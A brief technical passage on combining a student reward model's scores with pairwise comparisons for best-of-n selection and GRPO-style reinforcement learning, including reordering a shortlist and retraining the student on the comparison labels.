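Hybrids suit best-of-n selection better than reinforcement learning, where responses outside the shortlist also need accurate scores. One option for reinforcement learning is to keep the student's scores for the whole group and use the comparisons only to reorder the shortlist, so that the best of the top three gets the highest of their three scores. In GRPO, it may be more useful to compare responses with nearly equal student scores, wherever they rank. Either way, the developer can retrain the student on the comparison results, which are new labels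 on the current policy's responses.
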